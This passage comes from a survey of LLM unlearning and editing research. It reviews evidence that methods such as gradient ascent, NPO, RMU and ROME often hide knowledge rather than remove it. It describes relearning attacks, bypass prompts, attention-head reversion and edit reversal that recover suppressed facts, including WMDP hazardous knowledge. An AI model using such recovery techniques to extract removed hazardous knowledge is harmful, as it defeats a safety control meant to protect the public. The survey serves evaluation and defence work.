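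The same experiment also tested forgetting on questions that require several steps of reasoning. On Llama 3 8B, NPO scored 0.406 for forgetting on these questions and AlphaEdit 0.348, both well below their scores on direct questions, so both methods left much of the knowledge accessible through indirect questions. On Mistral, NPO removed nearly all the answers to both kinds of question, so this weakness also depends on the model.

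The refusal rates are harder to reconcile with the idea that suppression leaves a model evasive. Dahal and colleagues counted no refusals with gradient ascent or NPO. With AlphaEdit, the refusal rate was 22.5% on Llama and 24.0% on Mistral, and with DPO it was 11.0% and 49.9%. In this test, refusals appeared only with methods that can take a refusal as their target, although other researchers have seen spurious refusals after gradient ascent and NPO. Dahal and colleagues give a single refusal rate for each method, which doesn't show how many refusals concerned facts the model should have kept.

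## Tests of what remains in the weights

A model that seems to have forgotten an answer can still produce it when the question is reworded, asked indirectly or asked many times. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues found that almost all existing unlearning methods leak information under repeated sampling, even when the model's most likely answer doesn't reveal it. A model that passes all such tests may still contain the old fact, so researchers also look for traces of it in the model's weights and internal states.

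Residue matters much more for unlearning than for editing. Patil and colleagues' insertion edits worked in GPT-J even though the old answer was still detectable for nearly all CounterFact facts. Sometimes the old fact should survive an edit, since a model updated with the name of a new prime minister should still be able to name the previous one. In unlearning, residue is most risky when the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then inspect them or train the model further.

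### Reading concepts from the weights

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for knowledge directly in the MLP layers. They took the vector v that each neuron adds to the hidden state and multiplied it by E, the matrix that normally turns the last hidden state into token scores, to see which tokens the neuron promotes:

$$\text{scores} = Ev$$

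Hong and colleagues call vectors with an obvious theme concept vectors. One in Llama 2 7B gives high scores to "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand". They had GPT-4 rate how clear each candidate's theme was, then chose the best ones by hand. To check that a vector affects the model's answers, they added noise to it and kept it only if answers about its own concept changed while answers about five other concepts stayed similar. This left 105 vectors in Llama 2 and 180 in OLMo 7B.

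They then applied unlearning to each concept in the models and compared the concept's vector before and after. The table gives results for Llama 2, where 1 means no change. Needle is a control that is given the vector to target and destroys it.

| Method | Overlap in the vector's top tokens | Similarity of answers about the concept | Similarity of answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.372 | 0.449 |
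| NPO with a KL term | 0.980 | 0.400 | 0.496 |
| MEMIT, empty response | 0.725 | 0.207 | 0.565 |
| MEMIT, maximum uncertainty | 0.813 | 0.159 | 0.539 |
| Needle | 0.022 | 0.588 | 0.678 |

Gradient difference and NPO changed the answers a lot but hardly changed the vectors. Restricting NPO to the matrices that contain the vectors made almost no difference. MEMIT changed the vectors more, though most of their top tokens remained.

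A model may no longer be able to use a vector that is still intact, but Hong and colleagues also measured how active the vectors were for ten concepts. On ordinary questions, their average activation was 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after DPO. Most of the prompts designed to get round the unlearning raised the average, to as much as 3.14 after gradient difference. This suggests the methods had made the model use the vectors less without removing them.

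The test can't prove that a concept is gone. Needle almost completely destroyed the vectors, but the model's answers about the concept stayed closer to the originals than with any other method, so other weights must hold much of the same knowledge. The benchmark also covers only concepts that have a recognisable vector in an MLP layer.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a definition of complete removal. Suppose a model should forget whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the information is really gone, the weights should look no different from how they would have looked had the answer been the other year. With Y as the right answer, θ as the original weights and U as the unlearning procedure, this means

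$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0$$

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a retraining test. They train the unlearned model on four fifths of the facts it should have forgotten, then test it on the remaining fifth. They choose facts that don't help anyone guess one another. If accuracy on the untrained fifth recovers, the answers must have been in the weights all along.

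They ran the test on Llama 3 8B with gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Three datasets covered knowledge from pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions with overlapping items removed. A fourth consisted of invented birthdays, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. They unlearned plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, and reported the recovery rate:

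$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For pretrained knowledge, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, among models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the retain set. This rate somewhat overstates the recovery because guessing among four options already gives 25%. If the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, or about four fifths of the original's margin over guessing. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that retain accuracy fell to 25%, retraining recovered much of the model's knowledge of the years.

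For the birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers, though it remained high after RMU. An early version of the experiment had found recovery here too, but its dataset gave some names two different birthdays. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post about the correction, concludes that unlearning seems to have removed the birthdays from the weights. As a control, a model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so little hidden knowledge can remain in the two successful cases.

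Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model invented facts just before unlearning, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for pretrained knowledge. However, Deeb and Roger tested only one dataset learned through fine-tuning.

Recovering information is stronger evidence that a method hid it than failing to recover it is evidence of removal. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that uncovering some facts leaves the rest hidden. Deeb and Roger tried to build a hard case for the test by teaching birthdays to the first half of the layers and unlearning only with the second half, while the model had to keep other people's birthdays. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining raised it to 83%, so the test still worked.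 The test doesn't work for skills like programming, where practising on some problems helps with the others.

Other relearning tests are easier to misread. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some of them add substantial new information to the model, so the model may learn the tested material from the test itself. Such learning can't easily explain every recovery. In one case the paper describes, training on just five examples from the retain set raised accuracy on the forget set to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% before unlearning.

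*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports a similar effect from training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. WMDP accuracy rose for five of six unlearning methods, although with gradient difference the model's general knowledge also improved. Only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers looked genuine. The rest came with contradictory reasoning or broken text, which multiple-choice scoring doesn't detect.

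A low score after relearning can also be misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. RMU regained 27 percentage points on WMDP, and a variant of RMU regained 30. Some other versions regained little, but only because unlearning had already severely damaged the model's general behaviour.

### Components that still carry the old answer

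An edited model can return to its old answer when the prompt mentions that answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. For example, they edit Llama 3 8B to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president. The model completes a sentence about who is president with Trump when given the sentence alone, but goes back to Biden if a question about Biden comes first.

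When a short encyclopaedia passage about the old answer was placed before the prompt, the old answer returned in 55.0% of cases after ROME edits and 72.5% after AlphaEdit edits. Xie and colleagues included only facts whose old answer had already come back after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary edits fail.

Xie and colleagues compared the hidden states with and without the added text to find where the old answer came from. At the last token of the subject, the new answer ranked above the old one throughout the early layers, so that part of the edit was still working. The old answer entered later, at the end of the prompt, through certain attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. When they switched these heads off after ROME edits to Llama 3 8B, the old answer's probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, while the new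 answer's rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. The heads therefore cause only part of the reversion.

It is less clear that the heads were recalling a stored fact, because the added text contains the old answer and attention heads can copy words from earlier in a prompt. Testing the same heads on prompts that mention a different wrong answer would help distinguish copying from recall.

Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in what they call superficial unlearning. They used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.2 3B forget one target at a time, then collected 50 cases, covering 26 targets, in which the model refused the plain question but answered an altered one. Heads in the later layers again carried the old answer, though the signal was weaker. A head counted as active only if its own output gave the old answer a probability above 2%, compared with 10% in the editing experiments. Removing the 10% of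 directions in these heads that contributed most reduced the old answer's probability from 54.0% to 29.0%.

This experiment can show that certain components help bring an answer back, but not how common the problem is, because it only included cases where unlearning had failed. ROME and MEMIT never change the attention layers, so it isn't surprising that an old answer survives there. But gradient ascent can change weights throughout the model, and it still left a similar way to recover the old answer.

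### Undoing an edit

Attempts to reverse an edit provide more direct evidence that the old fact survives. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wanted to protect models against malicious edits. They assumed that a defender has the edited model but not the original weights, and doesn't know which fact changed.

Youssef and colleagues expected ROME's rank-one update to stand out among the edited matrix's strongest components, so they removed up to 15 of these. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest component had almost the same direction as the update, while in Llama 3 8B the update was spread over several components. The table gives the best result for each model on 310 edited facts.

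| Model | Original answer returns | Inserted answer remains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.9% | 26.1% |

The method uses only the edited model, so the original answer must still have been present in the remaining components or in other layers. Removing the new answer was easier than restoring the old one. For about 14% of the facts, Llama 3 ended up giving neither answer. The scores count only the first token of each answer. The main experiments undo insertions of false answers, so they don't show how well a suppression edit would withstand the same treatment.

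Many edits also seem to rely on the same few weights. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) trains a single mask that switches off a small part of the edited weights. According to *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), masking under 10% of the edited weights reversed more than 70% of ROME and MEMIT edits not used to train the mask. The latter paper studies a model that learns facts one after another. Even when the model got an earlier fact wrong after learning twenty more, its probabilities still showed traces of that fact.

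### Methods that leave less behind

With some newer unlearning methods, less of the unlearned knowledge returns when researchers retrain the model. *Unlearning That Lasts* used its method, JensUn, to unlearn facts from five topics, then retrained the model on two of them. On the other three, the model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 training steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a component called MCU, which targets less prominent directions in the model's internal representations. MCU lowered accuracy after relearning on WMDP and on Deeb and Roger's dataset of years, with little effect on general knowledge. Combining it with CIR, the technique that avoids updates along directions many facts share, gave the lowest accuracy.

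*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that a Zephyr-7B model unlearned with NPO alone answered 63% of test questions correctly after relearning from 60 biosecurity samples. Adding the paper's method, BECON, lowered this to 36%. But BECON is a form of immunization, which aims to make a model difficult to fine-tune, and such a model can still contain the information. Deeb and Roger tested an earlier immunization method, RepNoise. With a wider search over training settings, they recovered as much as they got by fine-tuning the original model. A test with a fixed amount of relearning therefore can't show whether BECON removed the knowledge or only slowed its return.

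The size of the weight change is also an unreliable guide to how robust unlearning is. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a large change can look robust even though it mainly altered weights that the retained knowledge needs, while a small change to the right weights may last. This agrees with the experiments on planted data, where changing the right weights reduced later leaks of email addresses.

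### Training a fresh model on the outputs

An unlearned model might be safe if it behaved exactly like one that had never seen the forgotten data, but researchers can check this only on some prompts. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examined 820 unlearned candidates and found that many matched a retrained model on the wordings used in training but not on new paraphrases. For candidates that passed the check on training wordings, the forgotten facts were about 17 times as probable on the paraphrases as they were for a model that had never learned them. Only three candidates met all of the study's criteria for forgetting and retention, though the study attributes this to its strict thresholds.

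*Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a post by one of the researchers involved, describes an experiment that goes further. The researchers trained a small language model from scratch without the unwanted material, as a reference. They then distilled it into two other models, training each to imitate its outputs. One had already learned everything, including the unwanted material, and the other started from random weights.

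Both students matched the reference's outputs almost perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned them on the unwanted material. The student whose starting weights had already been trained on that material relearned it quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it slowly, at about the same rate as the reference. Since the two students had the same target and nearly the same outputs, the difference must have come from their starting weights. This is strong evidence that tests of ordinary outputs cannot show that material has been removed from a model's weights.

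It also suggests a remedy: unlearn with any method that changes the outputs, then train a fresh model to imitate the result (distillation). The fresh model learns only what the unlearned model's outputs convey. A version that needs less computing power starts from a copy of the unlearned model with noise mixed into its weights. More noise gives more protection but requires more training. On small models that had to forget Korean or arithmetic, the researchers matched the robustness of retraining with 60% to 80% of the computing power. The results were weaker on WMDP with Gemma 2 2B, where general knowledge fell by about 5% and some other methods achieved a similar balance. The researchers think this was because they had enough computing power for only a very short distillation.

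The post argues that robust unlearning with little compute may be impossible, because a network's knowledge is spread across weights that support many abilities. On this view, removal requires enough damage to those weights, but that damage doesn't guarantee removal. The experiment supports the argument for the cases it covers but doesn't rule out better methods, and the birthday result and JensUn's low recovery are both some evidence against the argument. Distillation is most attractive to developers who already plan to train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, since they would use most of the compute anyway.

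### When a retrained model also recovers the answer

Recovery does not always mean that unlearning failed. A model retrained without the forget set may also learn it quickly, because the remaining training data still covers the language, the subject and the form of the questions. It may even infer a missing fact, as when a page describing the Space Needle's view of Seattle's skyline lets it work out which city the tower is in. If an unlearned model recovers no more than a retrained one would, its extra recovery is zero, even if its score is high.

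*SHRED* (2026) builds this comparison into its relearning test. It trains each unlearned model on 40 of the 400 questions in TOFU's forget set and compares the gain with a retrained model's gain from the same 40. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also uses a retrained model. Its method, DareU, resisted relearning better than gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training but not as well as retraining, so it left some information in the weights that retraining would not.

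*UNO* (2025) briefly trained image generators on the class they had forgotten and got opposite results on two kinds of images. With handwritten digits, the retrained model produced more of the forgotten class than any of the unlearned models did. With photographs of faces, it produced less than all of them. Each figure comes from a single run, but the comparison with the retrained model was necessary to tell which recoveries indicated residue.

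*The Unseen Threat* (2026) turns the same idea into a measure for image classifiers. The measure compares how readily the unlearned model and the retrained model recognise slightly altered versions of the forgotten images. A ratio above 1 indicates residual knowledge, and a ratio below 1 indicates that unlearning went too far, as it did with gradient ascent.

*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) draws a different conclusion from a similar observation. Its restoration test recovered high accuracy on the forgotten classes even from a retrained classifier, because the representations from pretraining remained. The paper therefore recommends going beyond retraining, for example by resetting whole layers. This would be excessive for a request to delete particular records, where the retrained model is the standard for success. Going further makes more sense for hazardous knowledge, because a model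 that can quickly relearn such knowledge is dangerous even if it never saw the deleted documents.
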